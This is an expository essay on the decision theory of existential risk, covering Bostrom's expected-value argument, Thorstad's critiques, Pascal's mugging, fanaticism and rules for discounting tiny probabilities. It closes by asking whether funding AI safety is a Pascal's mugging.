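Bostrom then supposes that the largest estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, and that someone lowers the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values this at 10^20 lives, but his own figures give 10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^30. The correct answer is ten billion times larger than his, but his argument stays the same. He adds that if you saved a billion people, any good or bad effect this had on the risk of extinction would almost certainly matter more than the billion lives. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people who want to help humanity as a whole should do whatever most raises the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

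### If later centuries are dangerous too

Bostrom's first sum assumes that humanity, having escaped extinction now, goes on to live out the full billion years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what happens if every later century is as dangerous as this one. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is then:

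v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by two percentage points. If it survives, it has this century and can expect four more, so the cut is worth a tenth of a century (0.02 × 5). If the risk is only 2% a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by just 0.2 percentage points, but survivors can expect 50 centuries, including this one, so the cut is again worth a tenth of a century (0.002 × 50). When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival more, but the future it protects is shorter, and the two effects cancel out.

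This greatly reduces Bostrom's result. With a billion people on Earth, a century contains a billion 100-year lives. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity lasts five centuries on average, which is 5 × 10^9 lives. Lowering the risk once by a millionth of a percentage point then saves 10^−8 × 5 × 10^9 = 50 lives instead of 100 million, fewer than the 80 from counting only people alive today.

Thorstad also considers a model in which later centuries are more valuable than this one. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, the tenth is worth 100 times as much as the first. Cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 present centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 49,950 if it is 0.2%. So on this model, people who think extinction is more likely have less reason to believe that preventing it has astronomical value.

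Many of them would answer that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent technologies that can destroy them, and that those which survive become fairly safe. Thorstad calculates what it would be worth, in present centuries, to cut this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% a century during the perils and much lower afterwards:

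| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will pass after the weekend, she should do all she can to survive until Monday. If it will last a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might as well enjoy the days she has.

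The risk of extinction must therefore fall soon and stay very low, and Thorstad finds the arguments that it will weak. New technologies created the present danger, and still more powerful ones will follow. Humanity may grow wiser and more united, but unity alone would not make governments take the risk thousands of times more seriously, because a country with 5% of the world's population would have only twenty times as many people to protect if it merged with all the others. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, which could eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear extinction blame technology, and that the model assumes societies will divide their money optimally between consumption and safety.

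Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, adds that Bostrom's "one millionth of one percentage point" is larger than it sounds. Humanity would have even that much chance of lasting a billion years only if extinction risk averaged less than about two in a million per century. Many people who make the argument put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher.

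Thorstad applies the same corrections to a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by a hundredth. They assumed that, without a catastrophe, Earth would have ten billion people for a million years. On their highest estimate of the risk, 2% a century, each year of life saved costs 12.5 cents. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% a century, the cost rises to $50. If the spending lowers the biological risk for one century instead of for all time, it rises to $250. That is still far less than the tens of thousands of dollars governments often pay for a year of life, but more than the roughly $100 that the best global health charities need to provide one.

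Thorstad's third complaint is about the number of future people. Bostrom's figures describe how many could live, but standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below one billion. Settling other planets would also take time. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has modelled the value of the far future on the assumption that humanity spreads through space. According to the EA Forum's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, if settlers spend 1,000 years on each planet before moving to the next, work on existential risk is the better choice in Tarsney's model only when the chance of extinction stays below about 0.145% a century, a limit almost ten times stricter than without the delay.

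### A small chance of a very long future

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an essay on the same forum, replies that nobody can be sure the risk will stay high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that, if we avoid one catastrophe, no other kills everyone before then. Thorstad's point about later centuries then makes preventing extinction only 100 times less valuable. If there is a 1% chance that people will fill the universe with as many happy lives as they can, the population objection reduces the value by another factor of 100. Dividing 10^52 lives by 100 twice still leaves 10^48.

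The arithmetic is correct, and it does not require numbers as large as 10^52. Suppose you are 99% sure that the risk will be 20% in every century. You give the remaining 1% to the view that it will fall to one in a million after this century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth at least:

0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 200 centuries

Without the 1%, it was worth a tenth of a century. The average depends almost entirely on the longest futures, just as the expected harm from a fat-tailed distribution can come almost entirely from the worst outcomes.

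But the reply requires more assumptions than Bostrom's original argument did. One commenter on the essay observes that the reply also depends on there being a technology that, used well, would remove nearly all other dangers. The essay suggests that very advanced AI might do this, a possibility that Thorstad mentions but sets aside. The 10% figures are also the kind he criticised as a "nontrivial probability gambit", since nobody has ruled out that they are far too high.

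With stakes of 10^52 lives, however, it hardly matters whether they are. If each 10% were one in a trillion instead, preventing extinction would still be worth 10^26 lives. Evidence that a safe future is a billion times less likely than the essay assumes would hardly change the conclusion. We should be suspicious of an argument whose conclusion survives almost any correction to its probabilities, and a famous thought experiment shows why.

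### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars. Otherwise, the stranger says, he will use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill more people than anyone could write down in ordinary digits. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal, who had argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness in heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. In 2009 Bostrom retold it as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon talks Pascal out of his wallet. With some round numbers added, it goes like this:

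1. The mugger promises to come back tomorrow with twice the money. Pascal thinks there is hardly any chance of this, so he refuses.
2. The mugger raises the sum until it makes up for Pascal's doubts. Pascal replies that extra money is worth less and less to him, as Bernoulli said it should be.
3. The mugger therefore offers something that Pascal values just as much however much of it he already has: extra days of happy life, which the mugger says he can supply by magic.
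4. Pascal thinks this absurd. But he cannot be completely certain that it is false, so he gives it a probability of one in a quadrillion, or 10^−15.
5. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 10^18 days. The expected gain is 10^−15 × 10^18 = 1,000 days, for the price of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

The mugger wins because Pascal's utility has no upper limit, even though everything in the story is finite. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives the general proof in a footnote. If value is unbounded, then for any sure good x and any probability p above zero, some finite prize y is worth more than 1/p times as much as x. A chance p of getting y then has a higher expected value than x. The mugger only has to ask Pascal for his p and name a large enough y. Bernoulli's logarithm doesn't prevent this, because it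 rises slowly but without limit, so a bigger prize would still be enough.

Pascal might lower his credence p as the offer grows. If he more than halved it each time the prize doubled, no offer would ever be good enough. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested something like this for another puzzle about enormous prizes, because the more somebody promises, the less likely he is to be able to pay. This is sensible in everyday life. But Yudkowsky worried that a few symbols can name an unimaginably large number, so a story about that many people is hardly more complicated than one about a thousand, and it is hard to see why it should be proportionately less likely. *Contra Thorstad* adds that Pascal would have to be certain of his rule, because if he allows even a slight chance that credences should not fall that fast, the expected value is enormous again.

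The mugger might instead reward people who refuse, but that doesn't obviously justify refusing, because the two possibilities don't cancel out as they did for the dropped pencil. The mugger's word is some evidence, though extremely weak, that paying brings the reward, and with a prize this large, a minute difference between the two probabilities is enough to favor paying. Pascal could justify refusing by capping utility or by ignoring very small probabilities, but both policies have drawbacks.

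### Fanaticism and the devil's tickets

Philosophers call the general principle behind Pascal's problem "fanaticism". Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain.

His main example is a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to the first will certainly save one person from dying of malaria. The second studies whether future minds could run on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. The physicist Freeman Dyson once proposed positronium as a medium for computing. The same donation to this charity has a 1 in 10^100 chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives, and otherwise achieves nothing. Fanaticism implies that the donor should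 fund the positronium research, since even a large enough finite number of happy lives would justify the gamble.

If value is unbounded, the rule of maximising expected value implies fanaticism. Someone could therefore avoid fanaticism by giving up the rule, unless there are reasons to accept fanaticism that don't depend on the rule. Beckstead and Thomas offer one such reason, using a story in which you are on your deathbed. God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of the previous chance, and so on. Within an hour you have made 50,000 trades.

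| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

You die that night. Each trade looked like an improvement because it multiplied the prize by ten and barely changed the odds, but over all the trades you gave up a certain year of life for almost nothing. The argument for taking them has two premises. The first is that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. The second is that "better than" is transitive: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The devil could start from any sure good and keep offering trades until the probability was as close to zero as he liked, so the premises imply fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.

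Anyone who wants to avoid recklessness must therefore deny transitivity or accept timidity. Denying transitivity means saying that every trade was an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first, which Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to do. If you accept timidity, at some point you refuse a slightly riskier ticket no matter how much larger the prize becomes.

A raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives shows how hard it is to be timid. Someone offers to change the prize so that it saves 10,000 lives in 99% of the cases where you win and 999 in the other 1%. The change looks excellent, since you save one fewer life in a rare case and 9,000 more in all the other winning cases. Each further change multiplies the larger prize by ten and takes one more life from the smaller one. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves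 nobody. If every change is an improvement, this raffle is better than the original. A timid person would have to reject one of the changes, or a similar change in some other raffle.

But recklessness also leads to trouble. If some finite lifespan is good enough to justify a gamble, an infinite one must be too. So a reckless person would give up any finite good for any chance, however small, of an infinite one, as Pascal recommended.

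A second difficulty comes from the St Petersburg gamble. You flip a coin until it lands heads, and win 2 units if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three and so on. Each possible result adds one unit to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite, although you are certain to win a finite amount. Whatever you won, you would gladly trade it for another turn. The gamble is thus better than each of its possible results, which hardly makes sense. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any reckless theory, even one that does not use expected values, leads to gambles like this unless it gives up a still more plausible principle, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

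### Why ancient Egypt might matter

Another group of arguments concerns events that nobody can change. Suppose a distant galaxy will contain n happy lives with probability p, and none otherwise. You cannot affect it, but you can create lives here in one of two ways. Option B creates n lives with a very small probability q. Option C creates N lives with probability p. Say that N is a trillion times n, and p is a trillion times q. C seems far better. The table shows the total number of lives in both galaxies:

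| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy alone | n | 0 | 0 |
| With option B | n | n | 0 |
| With option C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

In total, B offers n lives with probability p + q, and C offers vastly more lives with the slightly lower probability p. Swapping B for C is therefore one of the devil's trades. A timid person must sometimes refuse such a trade, and would then deny that C is better, purely because of what might happen in a galaxy that neither option affects.

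Wilkinson reaches a similar result using an example about ancient Egypt. His argument relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that hardly anyone disputes. It holds that one gamble is better than another if the first gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some.

If fanaticism is false, then some safe option, say saving one life for certain, is no worse than a tiny chance, say one in 1,000, of saving any number of lives, however large. But if what matters is the total value of everything that ever happens, you should also include the happiness and suffering of the ancient Egyptians, about which you are very unsure. One extra life then makes little difference to your chance of reaching any particular total. If your uncertainty about Egypt is wide enough and has fat enough tails, a one in 1,000 chance of an enormous gain raises your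 chance of reaching every total by more than the one certain life does. The gamble is then better, by stochastic dominance. If your uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a standard fat-tailed curve, a width equal to the safe option's value divided by the gamble's chance of success is enough, which here means 1,000 lives.

So whether you should take the gamble depends on how unsure you are about ancient Egypt, although nothing you do will change what happened there. Wilkinson gives an even stranger version about the Indus Valley civilisation, which historians know less about. Suppose years of research could tell you exactly how good life there was. Adding the same fixed amount to both options should not change which is better, a premise he calls background independence. So you already know that, whatever you found, you would conclude that the gamble was no better than the safe option.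 Yet until you do the research, you have to say that the gamble is better. Wilkinson thinks accepting this is more absurd than accepting fanaticism.

### Russell's criticism

*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) shows that the principles that make these arguments attractive contradict one another. The galaxy argument relies on separability, the principle that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Russell constructs a case where separability cannot hold.

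Lottery W creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, with the same odds as the St Petersburg gamble. Lotteries X and Y have those odds too, but each creates one life fewer at every level, creating 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is clearly better than either. By separability, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. Russell links the lotteries with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. Each still has its original odds, but together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. Separability therefore implies that the two copies of W are better than a pair of lotteries that is exactly as good.

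So if only the number of happy lives matters, separability and stochastic dominance cannot both be true. Russell would sooner doubt separability. The galaxy argument still works if separability applies only to gambles with a finite number of possible results, and this weaker version is consistent with stochastic dominance. But it is hard to say why distant events should be irrelevant to these gambles when they are relevant to St Petersburg ones. Dependence on distant events also looks like a weaker objection to timid views if nearly everyone has to accept some of it.

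Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument has a worse problem. It assumes that if you would not judge one option better than another whatever you learned, you should not judge it better now. Fanaticism violates this principle. It implies that some gambles, like the St Petersburg game, are better than any finite amount they could pay. If one such gamble pays slightly more than another, it is the better gamble. Yet whatever amount it turned out to pay, you would not think that amount better than an unplayed turn at the other. You know in advance that you would change your mind, which is what Wilkinson found absurd in people who reject fanaticism. Two of his premises, this principle and stochastic dominance, therefore imply that fanaticism is false, so his premises cannot all be true.

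A weaker principle about learning avoids the contradiction, but combined with background independence and some further assumptions, it implies that people should be fanatical about enormous gains or enormous losses. So restricted versions of the principles support fanaticism, even though the general versions count against it. Russell thinks it is too early to be confident in either side.

### Where philosophers disagree

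Wilkinson says fanaticism has many opponents and few defenders. Bostrom presents the mugging as a reason to reject reasoning that would make Pascal pay, even though his own calculations about existential risk multiply vast numbers by tiny probabilities. Beckstead, in earlier work, and the philosopher Amanda Askell both treated even a weak form of fanaticism as enough to refute a moral theory. Others have proposed decision rules designed to avoid fanaticism. Wilkinson counts Pascal, Parfit and Alan Hájek among its defenders, but says even they mostly accept fanatical verdicts because expected value theory requires them.

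Much of the opposition rests on how absurd the verdicts seem, but Wilkinson doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that people may also bring in doubts that the examples are meant to exclude, such as whether someone is tricking them.

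These are good reasons to distrust the feeling that a 1% chance is nothing. They are less convincing for a chance of one in 10^100, where the experiments provide little evidence. It may be right to ignore a chance that small even though it is wrong to ignore 1%, but anyone who holds this view still has to explain which of the devil's trades to refuse.

Wilkinson finds the rule of maximising expected value more plausible because it leads to fanaticism, which he thinks there are independent reasons to accept. Most philosophers reject the rule because it leads to fanaticism. In his own example, he accepts that it is better to give the $2,000 to positronium research, with a one in 10^100 chance of success, than to save a person from malaria.

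## Decision rules that give tiny probabilities less weight

Anyone who would rather save the malaria patient than fund positronium research needs a decision rule that gives a one in 10^100 chance less than its full weight. Philosophers and economists have proposed several, and one test case shows how they differ. Suppose you can either save ten people for certain or take a one in a million chance of saving 100 million. The long shot saves 100 people on average, so its expected value is ten times as high.

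### Putting a ceiling on utility

Unlike Bernoulli's logarithm, a utility function with an upper bound can stop a large enough prize from making up for any odds. A simple one, for n lives saved, is:

u(n) = n / (n + 1,000,000)

However large n becomes, u stays below 1. Saving ten people for certain has a utility of about 0.00001, while the long shot has an expected utility of about 0.000001, so saving the ten is better. On this scale, a one in a million chance of saving any number of people is never worth more than saving about one person for certain.

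This function caps total value, whereas Pindyck capped the value of one extra unit of consumption. Standard decision theory allows a cap on the total. Tarsney (2018) explains in *Exceeding Expectations* that the usual axioms require you to maximise the average of some function that rises with the number of lives saved, but don't specify its shape.

The drawback is that even huge gains add little utility near the ceiling. Saving a billion people for certain has a utility of 0.9990. A 99.9% chance of saving all eight billion people alive has an expected utility of 0.9989. You would therefore have to let seven billion people die to avoid a one in 1,000 risk of saving nobody. Replacing the million in the formula with a trillion avoids this result, but then the long shot in the test case becomes the better choice again.

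### Treating small probabilities as zero

Small-probability discounting is simpler. You choose a threshold t and leave out every outcome that is less likely than that:

Value = the sum of p × v over all outcomes with p ≥ t

The idea is as old as the St Petersburg gamble. Nicholas Bernoulli, who proposed the gamble in 1713, suggested that a run of more than five tosses was "morally impossible", according to the post *People neglect small probability events*. In his version, each result adds half a ducat to the average, so the game is worth 2.5 ducats if you stop counting after five tosses. People seem to do something similar. In an experiment described in the same post, letting the game run longer did not raise the value participants placed on it once the top prize exceeded 16 euros. The economist Robin Hanson suspected that participants were limiting how many possibilities they thought about,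 rather than neglecting small chances as such.

In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon set the threshold for ignoring a chance at one in 10,000. Among recent philosophers, Nicholas Smith has called sufficiently small chances "rationally negligible", and Bradley Monton has defended ignoring them, largely to avoid fanaticism, as Tarsney (2023) notes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*.

The long shot in the test case is worth nothing under Buffon's threshold, but its full 100 lives under a threshold of one in ten million. It is hard to justify one threshold over another, and a great deal can depend on the choice. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Kent (2026) recalls that colleagues resisted his criticism of early safety assessments for particle colliders. He had pointed out that an upper limit of two in 100,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth still allows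 about 100,000 expected deaths. Under Buffon's threshold, those deaths would count as zero.

A threshold also gives different answers depending on how you divide up a risk. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), a post on the EA Forum, estimates that crossing a British road without looking both ways carries a risk of serious injury of about eight in a million. With a threshold of one in 10,000, you could ignore that risk each time you crossed. But someone who crossed this way once a day for 50 years would have about a 14% chance of being seriously injured.

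The same thing can happen within a single gamble. Suppose a raffle has 100,000 tickets, 1,000 of which win, and each winning ticket would save a different village. If you count "some village is saved" as one outcome, its probability is 1%, which is high enough to take seriously. If you count each village separately, every good outcome has a probability of one in 100,000, and the raffle is worthless under the rule. One repair is to rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore a fixed share of the probability at each end, so that how you describe the outcomes no longer matters. This works for the raffle but not for the road, because each crossing is a separate decision.

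### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak leaves the probabilities and utilities as they are and changes how they combine. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here x₁ is the worst outcome, x₂ is the next worst, and so on, and p₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better. The function r describes a person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious and gives a 50% chance of something better a weight of only 25%.

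With r(p) = p² and each life counting the same, the long shot in the test case is worth (1/1,000,000)² × 100 million, or 0.0001 lives, so under this rule you should save the ten. But a prize of more than 10^13 lives at the same odds would outweigh the ten, so Pascal's mugger would only have to promise more. Stopping him would require either setting r to zero for small probabilities, which brings back the threshold, or capping utility.

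Following the rule can also mean giving up a lot of expected value at ordinary odds. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, imagines that 1,000 people have caught a deadly disease. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody. The other is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the 400, and Zhao grants that this seems permissible. Someone who used r(p) = p² would value the risky response at 250 lives, so she would choose the safe one even if it saved only 251, giving up 249 expected lives to avoid the risk.

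Risk aversion does not always count against acting on small probabilities. Just as it favours fire insurance, it can favour preventing a disaster that would affect everyone. Suppose that humanity has a 5% chance of extinction and someone can lower it to 4.9%. If survival is worth 1 and extinction 0, expected value rises by 0.001. With r(p) = p², the gain is:

0.951² − 0.95² = 0.0019

The cautious person values this reduction in extinction risk almost twice as much as someone who maximises expected value. But if extinction were 90% likely, she would value the same reduction only a fifth as much as that person would, because survival would then be unlikely.

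### Comparing the chances at every level

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposes a rule that needs neither a threshold nor a special attitude to risk. You may choose any option unless another one stochastically dominates it. Wilkinson applied the same test in his argument about ancient Egypt. Tarsney illustrates the rule with a coin toss and two tickets, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $2 on tails. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2, so nobody should choose the heads ticket.

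Neither option dominates in the test case. Saving ten people for certain gives a better chance of saving at least ten, while the long shot gives a better chance of saving at least 11, so the rule lets you choose either. But it also lets you choose a 51% chance of saving ten people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to leave such choices unranked and would use dominance only when expected values fail.

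Tarsney's answer uses uncertainty about the rest of the world, as Wilkinson's argument did. Suppose you can take a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or to cause one death. You care about the total value in the world, and you are very unsure how much there is already. Call that amount B. For any total x, the gamble makes reaching x more likely if:

½ × P(x − 2 ≤ B < x) > ½ × P(x ≤ B < x + 1)

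The left-hand side covers the cases where the world's total would have fallen just short of x but the two saved lives make up the difference. The right-hand side covers the cases where the total would have reached x but the death brings it below. If your uncertainty about B is spread widely enough, a range two lives wide has nearly twice the probability of a neighbouring range one life wide. The gamble then raises the chance of reaching every total, so it dominates doing nothing.

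Tarsney calculates how likely success must be when B has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its central value. Both gambles below also have a 50% chance of causing one death.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success needed for higher expected value | Chance needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

Dominance requires almost exactly what expected value does for the everyday gamble, but for the one that relies on a small chance of a large gain, success has to be about 12 times as likely as expected value requires before dominance obliges you to take it. Tarsney can therefore calculate the boundary between ordinary gambles and Pascal's instead of choosing it.

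The boundary moves, however, as uncertainty about the world grows. On the same kind of curve, the one-in-a-million chance in the test case dominates saving ten people once the middle half of the distribution for B is more than about 14 million lives wide. Tarsney thinks a range of 1,000 lives is implausibly small. The number of people who have ever lived is uncertain by billions, and nobody knows how good their lives were on average. Anyone who includes this uncertainty in B is probably obliged to take the long shot. The result also requires the distribution for B to have tails at least as fat as an exponential curve's. With a thin-tailed normal distribution, the long shot would not dominate, however wide the curve, so a choice about saving lives today would depend on the shape of someone's uncertainty about the distant past.

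### Do averages matter only for repeated bets?

A common objection to using expected value is that an average means little if you can make a bet only once. *People neglect small probability events* quotes the mathematician John Baez, who says that expected values matter "when you make the same small bet over and over again". He thinks it may be wise to be risk-averse when the stakes are higher and there will be no second chance.

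Probabilities matter even when a choice is unique. A patient who will have one operation in her life should still prefer a 1% risk of dying to a 2% risk. The usual defence of expected utility does not depend on repetition. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose, even in a single decision, as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. This allows for the risk aversion Baez has in mind, since the function can curve.

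Zhao offers a reason for most people to go further and maximise the expected number of lives saved. Even a unique decision belongs to a long series of different decisions under uncertainty, made by one person over a lifetime or by many people. Suppose that disease-control agencies face 100 outbreaks like the one in his example. If they always play safe, they save 40,000 people. If they always take the risk, they save 50,000 on average, with about a 1.8% chance of saving fewer than 40,000. (Zhao gives 2.8%, which includes the chance of saving exactly 40,000.) The average gain from taking the risk grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the typical deviation from that average grows only with the square root of the number. All but extraordinarily risk-averse people would therefore want the agencies always to choose the option with the higher expected value. Zhao argues that each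 agency should act on the policy that people would prefer for the whole series.

Zhao's argument requires that outcomes be independent and that no single decision have stakes high enough to outweigh the rest. Human extinction breaks the second condition, since no later run of good luck could make up for it. The argument therefore does not show that a government should be risk-neutral about extinction. But someone who rejects reasoning from averages because extinction can happen only once has a reason to be more cautious about it than expected value requires.

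### Is work on AI risk a Pascal's mugging?

People have been comparing work on AI risk to Pascal's mugging for well over a decade. *People neglect small probability events* quotes an interview in which the charity evaluator GiveWell told the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, that it accepted many of the institute's controversial premises but doubted its team and approach. Some people had argued that the institute deserved support even if its chance of success was infinitesimal, but GiveWell rejected this argument as a Pascal's mugging.

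*Most* small probabilities aren’t pascalian* answers people who worry that they are falling for such an argument because they put the risk from AI at "only" one in 1,000. The post points out that societies routinely guard against dangers of one in a million and call it prudence:

- A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and such a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still train for it and make a plan before each take-off.
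- Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the chance of an impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century.
- People vote in national elections even though the chance of casting the deciding vote may be well below one in a million.

Estimates of the danger from AI are far higher than one in a million. The median LEAP expert put it at 2% by 2050, which is 20,000 times as high as one in a million. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put it at 0.12%, which is more than 1,000 times as high.

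Two readers of the post objected that the size of a probability is not the only thing that matters. One would act on a one in a trillion chance if the evidence for it were as solid as flight records or asteroid surveys. Estimates for AI have much less evidence behind them. The other reader described multiplying five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five were off by that much in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 100,000. The post's author agrees that a sceptic might lower the estimate by orders of magnitude. Weak evidence and compounding errors are good reasons to adjust an estimate before using it, but they don't justify ignoring the adjusted estimate.

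In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues that a high risk of disaster is not enough to answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, because what matters is the probability that your own action averts the disaster. Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The probability of hell is 50%, but you would still keep your wallet, because paying would almost certainly not change the result.

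This shows that comparing the LEAP experts' 2% with the threshold of one in a million is the wrong test for anyone deciding what to do with her own money or career. The aviation example holds up better, because one pilot's briefing before one flight lowers the chance of a crash by far less than one in a million, and we still want pilots to do it.

Thornley argues that AI safety is not a mugging because an individual's chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough, given that anyone reading his post is at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. He gives no figure, though, and being connected to powerful people through a chain of introductions is weak evidence of being able to change what they do. One commenter under the post said that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually talking about what society should do. For the United States government,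 a high risk does suggest a reasonable chance of lowering it. Another commenter pointed out that many actions, each with a tiny chance of mattering, can add up to a large change in the risk.

### One donor and one government

Suppose a $10 billion programme of AI safety work would lower the chance of human extinction from 5% to 4.9%, with every dollar contributing equally. These figures are illustrative and optimistic. Shulman and Thornley cautiously estimated that a package costing up to $400 billion would lower the risk from all global catastrophes by 0.1 percentage points.

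A government that pays for the whole programme has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction. If it counts only its own 330 million citizens, as an American agency would, the expected number of lives saved is 330,000. If each life is valued at $10 million, saving 1,000 would justify the cost.

A donor who gives $10,000 pays for a millionth of the programme, so her chance of making the difference is one in a billion. If she counts all eight billion people alive, her gift saves eight lives in expectation. Her $10,000 could instead save about three people with little risk of failure, based on GiveWell's January 2025 estimate that the most cost-effective health programme it had studied saved a life for about $3,500.

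| | Donor, $10,000 | Government, $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of preventing extinction | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Lives needed to justify the money | 3 | 1,000 |
| Expected lives saved | 8 | 330,000 |
| Ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 330,000 |
| Buchak's rule, applied to the difference the money makes | 0.000000008 | 330 |
| Buchak's rule, applied to what happens to humanity | 15 | 627,000 |

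Under Buffon's threshold, the government should fund the programme and the donor should support the health charity. But a million donors could fund the programme together. If each ignored her one in a billion chance, they would collectively pass up the same one in 1,000 chance that a government would act on under the threshold. The road example has the same problem, with many crossings instead of many people.

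The last two rows use the same cautious attitude, r(p) = p², but reach opposite conclusions. If the donor cares about the difference she makes, her donation is a long shot that will almost certainly achieve nothing, but if she cares about how things turn out for humanity, it slightly reduces the risk of a disaster, as insurance does. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues for the second view. A voter's preferred candidate might have an even chance of winning. One more vote changes that chance very slightly, but neither winning nor losing is improbable. Likewise, a 5% chance of extinction isn't tiny, even though the donation changes it only slightly, so someone who ignores improbable outcomes has no reason to ignore extinction.

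Bounded utility can favor the long shot even more strongly than expected value does. Suppose the donor applies the function u(n) from the start of this discussion to the number of people left alive. With eight billion alive, utility is already so close to its ceiling that saving three more people adds almost nothing, while extinction would reduce it to zero. If the people saved by the health charity would also die in the catastrophe, funding AI safety is more than 20,000 times as good as funding the charity, compared with about three times on expected value.

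Tarsney proves that any rule that always avoids this kind of result is inconsistent. Suppose a rule always ranks saving one more life for certain above an extra one in 1,000 chance of a better outcome, however much better it is. Suppose also that a lottery has 1,000 tickets, where ticket 1 saves one person, ticket 2 saves two and so on. We then add one life to every ticket except the best, and cut the best from 1,000 lives to one. Under the rule, this is an improvement, because almost every result is better and the single loss has a probability of only one in 1,000. Yet the new lottery offers the same chances as the old one. After 1,000 such changes, each ranked as an improvement, every ticket saves the same number of people as it did at the start.

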